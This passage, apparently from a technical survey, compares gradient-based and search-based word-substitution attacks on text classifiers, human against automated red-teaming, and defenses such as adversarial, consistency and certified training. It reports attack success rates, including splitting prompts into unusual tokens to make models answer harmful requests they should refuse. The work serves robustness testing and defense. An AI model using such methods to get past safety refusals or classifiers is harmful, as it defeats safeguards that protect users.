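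GBDA cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, while the published attacks without gradients left it between 10.6% and 13.0%. But GBDA's similarity term only penalizes low similarity, so a large enough gain in adversarial loss can outweigh it. In one published example, a story about the European Union's membership talks with Turkey became a story about talks with Barcelona, and the label changed from world to business news. In another, "no assigned value" for pesticide in water became "varying assigned value", which probably changes the correct answer. Guo and colleagues report automatic similarity scores but no human check, so the success rate can't be corrected for cases like these.

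They also showed that an attacker can use gradients without white-box access to the target model. They optimized their texts on GPT-2 and then tried them on the BERT news classifier, using only its predicted labels. Accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 runs per input, compared with 12.6% after 357 runs for TextFooler. The 107 runs don't include the optimization on GPT-2, which took 100 steps with ten sampled blends each. Counting only runs of the target makes sense for an attacker who pays for each one, but it doesn't show which method uses less computation overall.

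### A comparison with the same candidates

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair test in *TextGrad*. They compared their own gradient method, also called TextGrad, with HotFlip and with a greedy search that first ranks the words in the text, as TextFooler does. All three methods drew candidate words from the same source and could change up to a quarter of the words.

TextGrad keeps two sets of probabilities, one for whether to change each position and one for which candidate to use there. It repeatedly samples altered texts from them, averages the gradients over 20 samples, and adjusts the probabilities. If it fails, it can start again up to ten times. The success rates against BERT classifiers were these:

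| Inputs | HotFlip | Greedy | TextGrad, one start | TextGrad, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 56.1% | 87.8% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| News items | 49.3% | 60.4% | 68.9% | 74.5% |
| Logical inferences (MNLI) | 54.4% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Logical inferences (RTE) | 45.5% | 60.7% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| Questions matched to answers (QNLI) | 48.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 70.5% |

HotFlip did worse than greedy search in all 15 combinations of dataset and model, while TextGrad did better in all 15. White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. HotFlip relies on a single estimate of each swap's effect, while greedy search measures the actual effect. TextGrad also uses real altered texts, and computes its gradients from them. Without the sampling and restarts, TextGrad's success rate on film reviews fell to 78.3%, below that of greedy search.

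The methods still used unequal amounts of computation. One start of TextGrad takes 20 steps with 20 samples each, or 400 forward and backward passes, while Hou and colleagues capped the searches without gradients at 2,000 runs. On film reviews, TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per input, TextFooler took 1.03, and BAE took 1.15. Hou and colleagues give no time for greedy search.

Hou and colleagues also tested smaller limits on the number of changes. With a limit of 5%, which is one word in a 20-word review, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of film reviews, greedy search on 18.0% and HotFlip on 9.3%. This is probably not good evidence for gradients in single-word tests, because the greedy search likely used its one change on the highest-ranked word. A complete search of all 50 candidates at all 20 positions would take 1,000 runs, which is within the cap, and TextGrad could not beat it.

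The human check casts more doubt on the results than the differences in computation do. Four readers labelled 100 altered reviews from TextGrad and 100 from BAE as positive or negative without seeing the original label. On average, they gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's reviews and 39.75% of BAE's. Since there were only two labels, readers agreed with the fooled model more often than with the original label. Multiplying TextGrad's 93.5% by 0.435 leaves about 41% of the reviews with a confirmed adversarial version. TextGrad still outperforms BAE after this correction, but most of the model's apparent failures disappear.

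Yoo and colleagues provide a smaller but cleaner comparison, in which only the ranking of the words differed. On long business reviews with embedding neighbours as candidates, ranking by gradient size succeeded on 33.2% of inputs with 55 runs, and ranking by deletion succeeded on 33.7% with 189. Ranking by gradient size thus took about 70% fewer runs and had almost the same success rate. With the larger HowNet lists, though, it succeeded on 77.6% of inputs, compared with 91.9% for ranking by deletion.

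### Rules for a fair comparison

These studies suggest that gradients save the most work when the list of possible replacements is very long, as when Xu and colleagues estimated κ for about 20,000 words. A synonym test may have only ten candidates per word, and a tester can often afford to run them all. To find out how much a gradient helps in a particular test, a comparison should meet these conditions:

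1. **Inputs.** Give every method the same inputs, all of which the model answers correctly, and let every method return the unaltered text if it finds nothing better.
2. **Objective.** Have every method maximize the same quantity, such as the fall in the correct answer's probability, and define success in the same way. If the model's answers vary, sample the same number for each method and for the unaltered text.
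3. **Meaning.** Use the same candidate list, filters and limit on changed words. Then have people check the successes without knowing which method produced them.
4. **Computation.** Count everything: forward passes, backward passes (each costs roughly as much as two forward passes), and calls to models that write or check the text. Report success at several budgets, because the order can change. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on film and business reviews, searches that rank the words first led when few runs were allowed, but greedy and beam search later overtook them.
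5. **Access.** State whether each method used gradients, probabilities or only labels. A white-box method may find more failures because it has more information, which matters to a developer but not to an outsider who can't get that information.
6. **Chance.** Include a search that tries the same number of candidates at random.

For single-word changes, a tester can also find every failure in advance by running all the allowed substitutions. If each word of a 20-word review has ten candidates that passed the filters, that means 200 altered reviews. The tester can then count how many of the failures each method finds in its first 20 runs. If the gradient search finds most of them and the random search finds about a tenth, using the gradient saves many runs.

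## Comparing with human red-teaming

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs on which a model fails. The searches described so far are automated, but people can also search by rewording an input and watching how the output changes. A person can restructure a sentence or use knowledge of its context, which a word-swapping program can't do, but the program can try thousands of swaps in the time a person takes to think about one.

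### People and programs on the same task

The most direct comparison comes from Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They hired 43 crowd workers to fool a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Each worker had four reviews and could replace words but not add or delete them. The instructions were to preserve the meaning and the grammar. After each change the workers saw the classifier's new confidence, and the interface highlighted words according to their masking scores. Four programs then attacked the same 170 reviews, and other workers rated the results:

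| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Fall in naturalness (5-point scale) | Words changed | Model runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 4.0% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 8.4% | 515 |
| SememePSO (uses sememes) | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 5.4% | 140,956 |

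The last three columns cover only successes that kept the sentiment. Among these, there was no statistically significant difference in naturalness between people's changes and the programs'.

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews for which each attacker found an example that kept its label. People come last at about 28%, behind genetic search (33%), BAE (35%), SememePSO (82%) and TextFooler (92%).

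But keeping a long review's sentiment is a looser standard than keeping its meaning. One reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed this word to "neatest", SememePSO to "deepest" and a crowd worker to "simplest". Raters still found all three versions strongly negative because the rest of the text was, but none of these words means "dullest". TextFooler's 92% would probably fall a long way if the changes had to preserve meaning, as it did when Morris and colleagues tightened its filters.

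The requirement to preserve meaning made the task much harder for people. In a practice round that allowed any word changes, the crowd workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time. Mozes and colleagues also gave the main task to language processing researchers, who succeeded less often than the crowd workers. The researchers may have followed the rules more strictly, or their expertise may not help with this task.

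Mozes and colleagues conclude that people were far more efficient because they needed only about 11 model runs per success. This count leaves out the runs that produced the highlights. Masking each word in turn takes 215 runs for a 215-word review, the average length in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Adding those runs would bring the human total close to BAE's, which includes the runs BAE uses to rank the words.

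People also needed much more time. The workers averaged 111 minutes for their four reviews, although the standard deviation of 120 minutes suggests that some took long breaks. In total, they took about 80 hours to produce roughly 48 examples that kept their sentiment, or 100 minutes per example. TextFooler took about one second per input in Hou and colleagues' tests, though on shorter reviews.

### The words people choose

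People and programs also chose different kinds of words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), a follow-up on the same data, compared how common the original words and their replacements were in the classifier's training data. The words people replaced were typically about 1.8 times as common as the replacements. For the programs, the ratio ranged from about 4.5 for genetic search to 12 for TextFooler. People's replacements were closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except genetic search, as measured by counter-fitted embeddings.

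Human testers mostly tried swaps that ordinary writers might make, while the programs often used rare words, such as "galling" for "annoying". A failure on a common synonym is more likely to affect real users. A tester could get some of this benefit from a program by having it try common substitutes first.

The highlights had little influence on the order in which people replaced words (the correlation between a word's score and its turn was −0.05). The scores were still informative, since reviews in which people replaced higher-scoring words were somewhat more likely to flip (a correlation of 0.26). Most of the change in the classifier's confidence came in the first six rounds of replacements. These patterns come from one small dataset and one classifier, so they may not hold elsewhere.

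### Rules that break many inputs

A single adversarial input may be a curiosity, whereas a replacement that works on hundreds of inputs points to something an engineer can fix. Ribeiro and colleagues automated the search for such replacements and compared their program with people. It needs only the model's outputs, and works as follows:

1. **Paraphrase.** Translate each correctly answered input into Portuguese and French and back again in many ways, and keep the versions that change the model's answer.
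2. **Generalize.** Turn each change into several candidate rules. Changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" suggests the rules "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color" and "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]".
3. **Filter.** Discard rules that fail to preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time, according to an automatic score. "What" → "Which" fails because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?"
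4. **Select.** Choose a small set of rules that flip many different inputs, by repeatedly adding the rule that contributes most beyond those already chosen.
5. **Review.** Show the rules to a person, who rejects any that change the meaning.

The score in steps 1 and 3 comes from the translation models:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

P(x′ | x) is the probability that translating x and back produces x′. The division is necessary because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them, and each would otherwise score low. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgments to set the threshold for equivalence at 0.0008.

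They first tested the program on single inputs. Three crowd workers each had ten attempts at rewording every one of 100 inputs per task, with immediate feedback from the model. At least ten other workers judged whether each result kept its meaning. The tasks were answering questions about pictures and classifying film reviews:

| Who found a semantically equivalent adversarial input | Questions about pictures | Film reviews |
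|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 47 | 45 |
| Only the program | 54 | 47 |
| Both | 54 | 31 |
| Neither | 145 | 177 |

People and the program succeeded about equally often, but mostly on different inputs. Of the 155 picture questions that at least one of them broke, both broke only 35%. For reviews, the share was 25%.

The examples help explain why. The program found that changing "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?" altered the answer, a substitution the workers had missed. The workers found "What is the blue van's location?" for "Where is the blue van?", which changes the structure of the sentence. On reviews, people's versions differed from the originals by an average of 43 characters and the program's by 9. People also used the pictures, as when one worker expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" This adds information and would fail a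 strict test of equivalence.

Combining the program with human judgment worked better than using either alone. Workers who chose the best of the program's five top-scoring suggestions succeeded on 45% of picture questions, compared with 36% for the program's first choice and 34% for people writing their own paraphrases. Many of the program's failures had therefore come from picking the wrong paraphrase, which people could easily correct.

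### Experts against the rules

In the second test, 26 students, graduates and professors with training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten replacement rules for each task. They could immediately see how many correct predictions each rule flipped. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and kept up to ten that they thought preserved meaning.

| | Questions about pictures | Film reviews |
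|---|---|---|
| Predictions flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the program's rules, after review | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

Per minute of an expert's time, reviewing rules exposed about eight times as many failures as writing them. This comparison doesn't count the computer time needed to generate the rules. The experts were told to finish in about 15 minutes, so the result doesn't show what they could have found in a day.

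Adding the experts' rules to the program's rules raised the share of flipped predictions by about 1.5 points on each task, so roughly half of the failures the experts found were ones the program had missed.

Human checking was essential for the picture questions, where the experts accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules on average. For example, they rejected "on" → "in", which changed the meaning of questions like "What is on the background?" For reviews, they accepted an average of 17.3 of 20. Their standard was sometimes generous, since most of them accepted "is" → "was".

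Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They applied the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted (four for pictures and 16 for reviews) to the training data, then retrained each model on both the original and altered examples.

| | Error on inputs altered by the rules | Error on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Picture questions, before → after | 12.6% → 1.4% | 44.4% → 45.7% |
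| Film reviews, before → after | 12.6% → 3.4% | 22.1% → 21.3% |

Retraining removed most of the known failures, and the changes on ordinary inputs were no larger than those from retraining with a different random start. But the test used the same rules as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models would still fail on synonyms that no rule covered.

### Giving people token scores

If people are good at judging meaning and programs are good at finding sensitive words, showing people the program's scores should help. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Trick Me If You Can* with people who write questions for Quizbowl, a quiz game. Each Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues, running from hard to easy, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As they wrote, the question writers saw the model's five best guesses and highlights on the words that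 had contributed most. For the neural model, the highlights came from the input-times-gradient score described earlier.

The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. A model they had not targeted answered 32.4% of the first-round questions correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary questions. The new questions were no harder for experienced players, who answered 89.7% of them correctly in a test, compared with 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

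Synonym substitution could not have exposed many of the weaknesses. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% used paraphrases of familiar clues, 26% used clues the models had never seen, and 25% needed several steps of reasoning. One question asked for the man honored by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place. The model answered Martin Luther King Jr. instead of Abraham Lincoln. Changing one word in an ordinary question would be unlikely to produce such a test. But these are new questions, not rewordings, so a wrong answer may show a gap in knowledge or reasoning rather than sensitivity to wording.

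The edit logs show that the highlights sometimes led directly to a model failure, as when an author replaced the highlighted word "molecules" with "species". Another author edited the highlighted words at every step, never fooled the model and gave up. Several authors said the interface was most useful for revealing which clues the model could already use. Wallace and colleagues had no comparison group writing without highlights, so the study can't show how much the highlights helped.

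Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did measure this, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to detect when the next sentence of a story injures a character, and paid contractors to write injuries that it would miss. Their tool highlighted tokens by gradient size. Clicking on a token opened a list of plausible replacements from a language model, sorted by how far each lowered the classifier's injury score. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals:

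| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool reduced the time by 35% to 41%. It combined highlights with suggested replacements, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The contractors had to keep the injury in the story but didn't have to preserve the original meaning, so their task was easier than finding a synonym that causes a failure.

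The adversarial training added about 19,000 examples, consisting of failures people had written by hand, machine paraphrases of those failures, and rewrites made with the tool. It roughly doubled the time needed to find another failure, whether or not people used the tool. Performance on ordinary stories did not measurably change. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, but counts this small could hide a real difference.

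Doubling the time is a modest gain, since a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. The contractors also attacked the final classifier with the same tool that had been used to produce some of its training data, so the classifier may have improved partly by learning to recognize that style of attack. The failures that contractors found later tended to be less blatant, with injuries that the text only implied. But when Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they still found blatant failures, partly because they searched differently.

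Suggestions can help even when people write their own questions from scratch. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had a model propose questions about a passage, which annotators could accept, edit or reject. The annotators worked over 30% faster, and the rate at which they fooled the target model rose more than fivefold.

### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

People can have a higher success rate than automated methods because they are allowed to make more kinds of changes. The crowd workers in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues could rewrite whole sentences, while those in the study by Mozes and colleagues could only replace words. A fair comparison of search skill would hold people and automated methods to the same limits. Measuring what human red-teaming adds would instead require letting people change whatever they liked, with one-word changes reported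 separately.

Programs can now rewrite sentences in some ways that only people could in 2018. SECA, described earlier, uses a language model to rewrite whole questions and can change their structure. The studies above used classifiers and question-answering models from 2022 or earlier, and programs that mostly replaced words or translated sentences back and forth. People's advantage in restructuring sentences is therefore probably smaller today, though people still need to check that the meaning has stayed the same.

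Human results also depend on who takes part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average. A company worried about skilled attackers should look at the best participants, while one worried about accidental failures might learn more from ordinary users. Comparing people with automated methods by number of attempts isn't fair either, because an automated attempt costs much less than a human one.

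The same problems affect safety testing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used automation solved 69.5% of the security challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people working by hand. But participants chose their own method, and automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports success rates of 75% with attacks designed by people and 78% with attacks proposed by a program. For both together, it gives 82% in one part of the paper and 86% in another.

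*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated searches find unnatural inputs that people often miss, and that people invent some strategies the searches don't find. This is consistent with the low overlap between people and the program on picture questions and film reviews.

### Measuring cost and overlap

These measures would make the comparison more useful than success rates alone:

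| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Valid failures per person-hour | Distinct valid failures / all hours spent searching and checking |
| Cost per valid failure | (Wages + computing + checking) / distinct valid failures |
| Overlap | Failures both methods found / failures at least one found |
| Unique share | Failures only this method found / all failures it found |

The hours should include unsuccessful searches and the time of every person involved. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), annotators working alone needed about 26 minutes to write a question that fooled the model. Pairs needed 46 person-minutes, or about 23 elapsed minutes, so they were hardly faster than one person. Groups of three needed 73 person-minutes, but this figure is especially uncertain because they produced only five successes.

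Counting distinct failures matters because a program can report the same weakness hundreds of times. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that ran 674 attacks in about three hours and succeeded in about 85% of them, but these figures don't show how many different weaknesses it found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead counts unique, validated failures per unit of time, and also reports whether each failure recurs in repeated trials.

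Figures from the study by Mozes and colleagues give a rough estimate of cost. If each of the 43 workers received the advertised $12.40 once, wages came to about $11 for each example that kept its sentiment. The raters who checked the results earned £1.50 for 30 texts. Each text received an average of 3.55 ratings each for sentiment and naturalness, so checking it cost about 36 pence. TextFooler produced 1.1 successes for each one that kept its sentiment, so each of those cost about 39 pence in checking, plus a little computing. People's examples were therefore around twenty times as expensive. A stricter test of meaning would raise both costs.

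Measuring overlap requires a rule for when two failures are the same. For word substitutions, they could count as the same if they affect the same input, the same word in that input, or the same word with the same replacement. The 35% overlap on picture questions is based on matching inputs only. The two stricter rules would give lower figures, and matching the input and word is probably the most useful to an engineer looking for sensitive words.

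Overlap also helps estimate how many failures nobody has found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes capture-recapture, a method that uses the numbers of defects found by one inspector, by the other and by both. The estimated total is

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

On picture questions, people broke 101, the program broke 108, and both broke the same 54. The estimated number of breakable cases is 101 × 108 / 54 = 202, about 47 more than the 155 that at least one of them broke. The formula assumes that people and the program succeed independently. If some inputs are easy for both, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also rougher because the 300 comparisons cover only 100 different questions, each attempted by three workers.

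With more than two testers, a similar method estimates how many kinds of failure remain unseen from the kinds found only once or twice. *STADS* (2018) applies this method, which ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, to software testing. If *a* kinds of failure turned up in exactly one test session and *b* kinds in exactly two, the number still unseen is at least about *a*² / (2*b*) when there are many sessions. Twenty kinds found once and eight found twice would suggest at least 25 more. These estimates cover only failures that the testers' methods could find, so even a thousand sessions of single-word swaps cannot be used to estimate how many failures require rewriting the whole sentence.

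## Training on the adversarial inputs and testing whether it helped

Developers can add the inputs on which a model fails to its training data, with the correct answers. This usually fixes those inputs, but it may not fix the underlying weakness, because a model can learn that "splendid" is praise without becoming more reliable on "stellar". Ribeiro and colleagues tested their retrained models with the same replacement rules they had used in training, so their results don't show whether the models improved on other replacements. Ziegler and colleagues had people search for new failures after retraining, and each one took about twice as long to find as before.

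### Training and retesting

A test that separates a real improvement from memorization goes as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into a training set and a test set, and run the search on the training set only. Set aside some replacement words too, so that no training example contains them.
2. Have people check the adversarial inputs, or at least a sample. Any that changed the correct answer would teach the model a mistake.
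3. Mix the adversarial inputs with unaltered ones, and train the model on both.
4. Train two more copies for the same number of steps, one on unaltered inputs alone and one on inputs with random replacements. These show how much of an improvement comes from extra training, or from variety of any kind.
5. Run a new search on the test inputs against each copy, with the same limits as before. Rebuild any ranking or word list for each copy, since training may have changed which words are influential.
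6. Repeat the search with the words set aside in step 1, and then with a method that played no part in the training, such as paraphrasing.
7. Measure clean accuracy, and check that the model still responds to changes that do alter the meaning.
8. Repeat the training from several random starts, because one run may be lucky.

Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Attack success before training | After |
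|---|---|---|
| Old failures, replayed | 100% | 4% |
| New search on the test inputs | 60% | 38% |
| New search, only words set aside | 60% | 52% |
| Paraphrases | 45% | 44% |

The new searches show that the model improved somewhat on new sentences, much less on new words, and hardly at all on paraphrases. Replaying the old failures suggests a larger improvement, with the problem almost gone.

The tester also needs to measure the validity rate again after training, because training may remove many of the real faults and leave the cases in which the substitute changed the meaning. If readers accepted 75% of the successes as valid before training and only 50% afterwards, the confirmed rate on the test inputs fell from 45% to 19%, a larger drop than in the raw rate.

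### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues designed SP-Defense to protect classifiers against single-word changes. It continues training with three kinds of altered input:

- Random replacement puts a random vocabulary word in a random position.
- Gradient-based replacement makes the swap that should lower the correct label's probability most. It estimates every swap from one gradient, taken at the original sentence. This is less accurate than blanking each word in turn, but a 43-word news item needs one pair of passes instead of 43.
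- Special-word replacement inserts a word that is much more common under another label (about 2.7 times as common, if the paper's logarithms are natural). It draws these words from the training texts, so it can include words that are missing from the classifier's vocabulary.

Half of each batch receives gradient-based replacements. Each example in the other half is either unaltered or has one of the other two kinds of replacement, chosen at random. Every altered example keeps its original label, although the method doesn't require the replacement to preserve the meaning.

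Xu and colleagues compared SP-Defense with random replacement alone and with A2T, a gradient-based attack that Yoo and Qi designed in 2021 to be fast enough to use during training. The table shows how far SP-Attack's success rate fell, averaged over four datasets:

| Training method | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 8.2 points | 0.6 points |
| A2T | 15.4 points | 4.7 points |
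| SP-Defense | 30.4 points | 21.2 points |

SP-Defense lowered clean accuracy by about half a point on average and never by more than 1.3 points. It also gave some protection against attacks not used in training. The success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which can change several words, fell in 20 of 24 combinations of attack, dataset and classifier.

### What the averages hide

The results for individual datasets vary widely:

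| Inputs | BERT, before → after | DistilBERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| News items | 82.7% → 33.7% | 89.9% → 43.1% |
| Film reviews | 93.5% → 61.8% | 73.2% → 73.4% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% → 68.8% | 85.1% → 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% → 64.4% | 94.2% → 68.4% |

SP-Attack still succeeded on more than 60% of inputs outside the news dataset. News may have been easier to fix because responding to its most influential words, such as "Linux", is less useful for classification than responding to those in film reviews, such as "never".

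DistilBERT did not improve on film reviews, but its starting rate of 73.2% was the lowest of the eight. Random replacement raised that rate to 92.2%, and A2T raised it to 88.8%. Further training of any kind may have made this classifier easier to attack, in which case SP-Defense offset the harm. A copy given the same amount of extra training on unaltered reviews would have settled the question, but Xu and colleagues did not report one.

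The clearest sign of memorization is that ρ, the share of input and word pairs in which the word can't flip the prediction, rose much more on training data than on test data. On film reviews, SP-Defense raised BERT's ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% on the training data, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on the test data. This removed nearly all the flips on training reviews but only about a quarter of those on new reviews. Random replacement left a similar gap, with a ρ of 98.2% on training data and 80.7% on test data. If the batch size stayed at 32, the extra training showed the classifier each of roughly 10,000 reviews about 60 times, giving it many chances to memorize their labels.

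### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the original, so it needs no correct answers. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) applied it to prompts with identical text split into different tokens. For example, "superb" could reach the model as "sup", "er" and "b" instead of "super" and "b". Because the text is the same, the meaning can't change, which avoids disputes about whether a synonym is close enough. However, the results may not carry over to synonyms.

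A frozen copy of the model served as a reference and answered the prompt split into its usual tokens. The copy in training received the same prompt split differently. Training minimized KL(P_ref‖P_new), the measure defined earlier as part of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over every position of the reference's answer. P_ref and P_new are the token probabilities of the reference and of the copy in training. For each prompt, the method drew eight random splits and trained on the two with the largest difference between P_ref and P_new. It also trained on the usual split each time, to discourage changes in the model's ordinary behaviour.

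Wolf and colleagues then searched for damaging splits separately against each trained model. They used 200 prompts that they had kept out of the training and that a model should refuse. The results for OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, were these:

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Extra training with the usual tokens only | 32.5% |
| Consistency training on harmless prompts only | 31.5% |
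| Consistency training with milder splits | 16.5% |
| Full consistency training | 2.0% |

The control with the usual tokens shows that extra training explains only a small part of the improvement. The choice of training data also matters. Training on harmless prompts moved the model's internal representations of differently split prompts much closer to those of the originals, but hardly changed its behaviour on the prompts that mattered.

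Consistency training gave uneven protection against other attacks. It raised the success rate of an attack that adds text to the prompt from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it from 41.0% to 22.5% on Llama 3.2 3B. It protected much better against random misspellings, even though the training had included none. Before training, changing eight characters raised OLMo's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. After training, the same number of changes raised it to no more than 1%.

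A variant that matches internal representations at the end of the prompt, instead of output probabilities, lowered the success rate of the added-text attack on all three models. For Gemma, the rate fell from 46.5% to 24.5%, but most of that drop came from the model failing to write a proper answer. Of the trained model's answers, 41% were degenerate, such as a single token repeated, and Wolf and colleagues did not count those as successful attacks. About 42% of the remaining answers were unsafe.

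The training also reduced accuracy. The version that matches output probabilities lowered OLMo's scores by 3.9 points on MMLU and 3.3 on GSM8K. It lowered Gemma's scores on the same tests by 10.4 and 9.2 points, and its score on a test of following instructions by 22.7. The version that matches representations at the end of the prompt lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 54 points, from 74.5.

Wolf and colleagues also trained on fewer different prompts, using more splits of each to keep the total the same. With output matching on Llama 3.2 3B, the extra splits did not make up for the missing prompts. If the same holds for synonyms, a developer would do better to collect more sentences than to generate more versions of a few. In a variant that matched representations along the whole answer, the number of prompts hardly mattered.

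### Training on synonyms and paraphrases

There is less evidence about language models trained on real changes of wording. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made models' answers much more consistent, and that one fine-tuned model became about as consistent as much larger ones. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that, compared with ordinary continued training, raised accuracy by an average of 2.5% on altered instructions that were not in the training data.

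Consistency alone is an incomplete goal, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase is perfectly consistent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on paraphrases chosen because they are hard for models, and evaluates it with a stricter score. Several programs each write eight paraphrases of a question, and a judge removes those that changed the meaning. The model gets credit for a question only if it answers every remaining version correctly. This score is the worst-case accuracy over a fixed set of rewordings, so it is a good measure to compare before and after training.

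In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to summarize articles using LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training small additions to them. Their method, S²R², compares the summaries of an original and an altered article segment by segment, and penalizes the segments whose meaning changed most. SMART, an older method, compares whole outputs. The table gives the relative fall in a summary's word overlap with the reference summary when synonyms replace words in the article.

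| Model and articles | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|
| BART, news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| BART, news (XSum) | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| T5, medical papers | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B, medical papers | 5.9% | 5.5% |

S²R² did slightly better than SMART in one of the four cases and worse in three. On a measure of whether the summary kept its meaning, the results for T5 were more favourable to S²R², with a change under synonyms of 0.12, compared with 0.37 for SMART. The results for Mistral were less favourable. The main comparison includes no model with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show how much either method helped.

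The paper's main result is an average fall of 0.0012 for BART on CNN/DailyMail, 81% less than with SMART. The changes for typos, synonyms and paraphrases are 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057 in size, which average 0.0026. They would average 0.0012 if the first two were gains that cancelled part of the loss from paraphrases. Averaging the sizes instead makes the reduction relative to SMART about 60%, almost all of it from paraphrases.

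Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) had a clearer success in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, mostly with a different kind of change. Their classifier labels medical papers by type of study, such as a randomized trial, so the disease under study should not affect the label. They replaced the names of diseases, drugs and the like with category markers in half the training examples. They also penalized the model for representations that revealed the paper's topic.

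The main test replaced every such name with a different one of the same kind, for instance a bladder cancer for "colorectal cancer", and added some random word edits. Training with both the markers and the penalty reduced the share of correct labels that the classifier missed on these altered papers from 25.4% to 19.9%, and slightly raised its score on unaltered papers, from 0.668 to 0.671. The markers accounted for nearly all of this drop, since markers alone reduced the share to 20.6% and the penalty alone left it at 25.3%. Putting markers in every training example lowered the scores on both altered and unaltered papers, presumably because it removed some useful information.

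This test changes the meaning but not the correct label, and it includes no search for the worst replacement. When true synonyms replaced 30% of the names, the trained and untrained classifiers differed little. The benefit became clear only when synonyms replaced at least half of the names, so the study offers little evidence about single synonyms.

Training against one kind of attack may also fail to protect a model against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that assign scores to texts. Training against HotFlip or GCG, which swap tokens, did not reliably help against attacks that insert new content. Training on inserted content usually helped less against swaps, although it transferred well in reward models, which rate other models' answers.

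### Certified training

Certified training starts with a list of allowed substitutes for each word. It then trains the model so that, for as many inputs as possible, a calculation can prove that no combination of these substitutes changes the output. Robin Jia and colleagues did this for text in 2019, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

The idea is easiest to see in a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word and labels the review positive if the total is above 0. Suppose the scores for the example sentence are these, with 0 for every other word:

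| Word | Score | Allowed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| "plot" | 0.1 | "story" (0.0) |
| "thin" | −0.6 | "flimsy" (−1.0) |
| "cast" | 0.4 | "ensemble" (−0.3) |
| "superb" | 2.0 | "excellent" (1.8), "splendid" (0.9) |

The original total is 1.9. The sentence has 24 versions, but we can find the lowest total without trying them all by adding the lowest score for each word: 0.0 − 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4. This total is negative, so the label can flip. If training raises the score of "splendid" to 1.5, the lowest total becomes 0.2, so all 24 versions must be positive.

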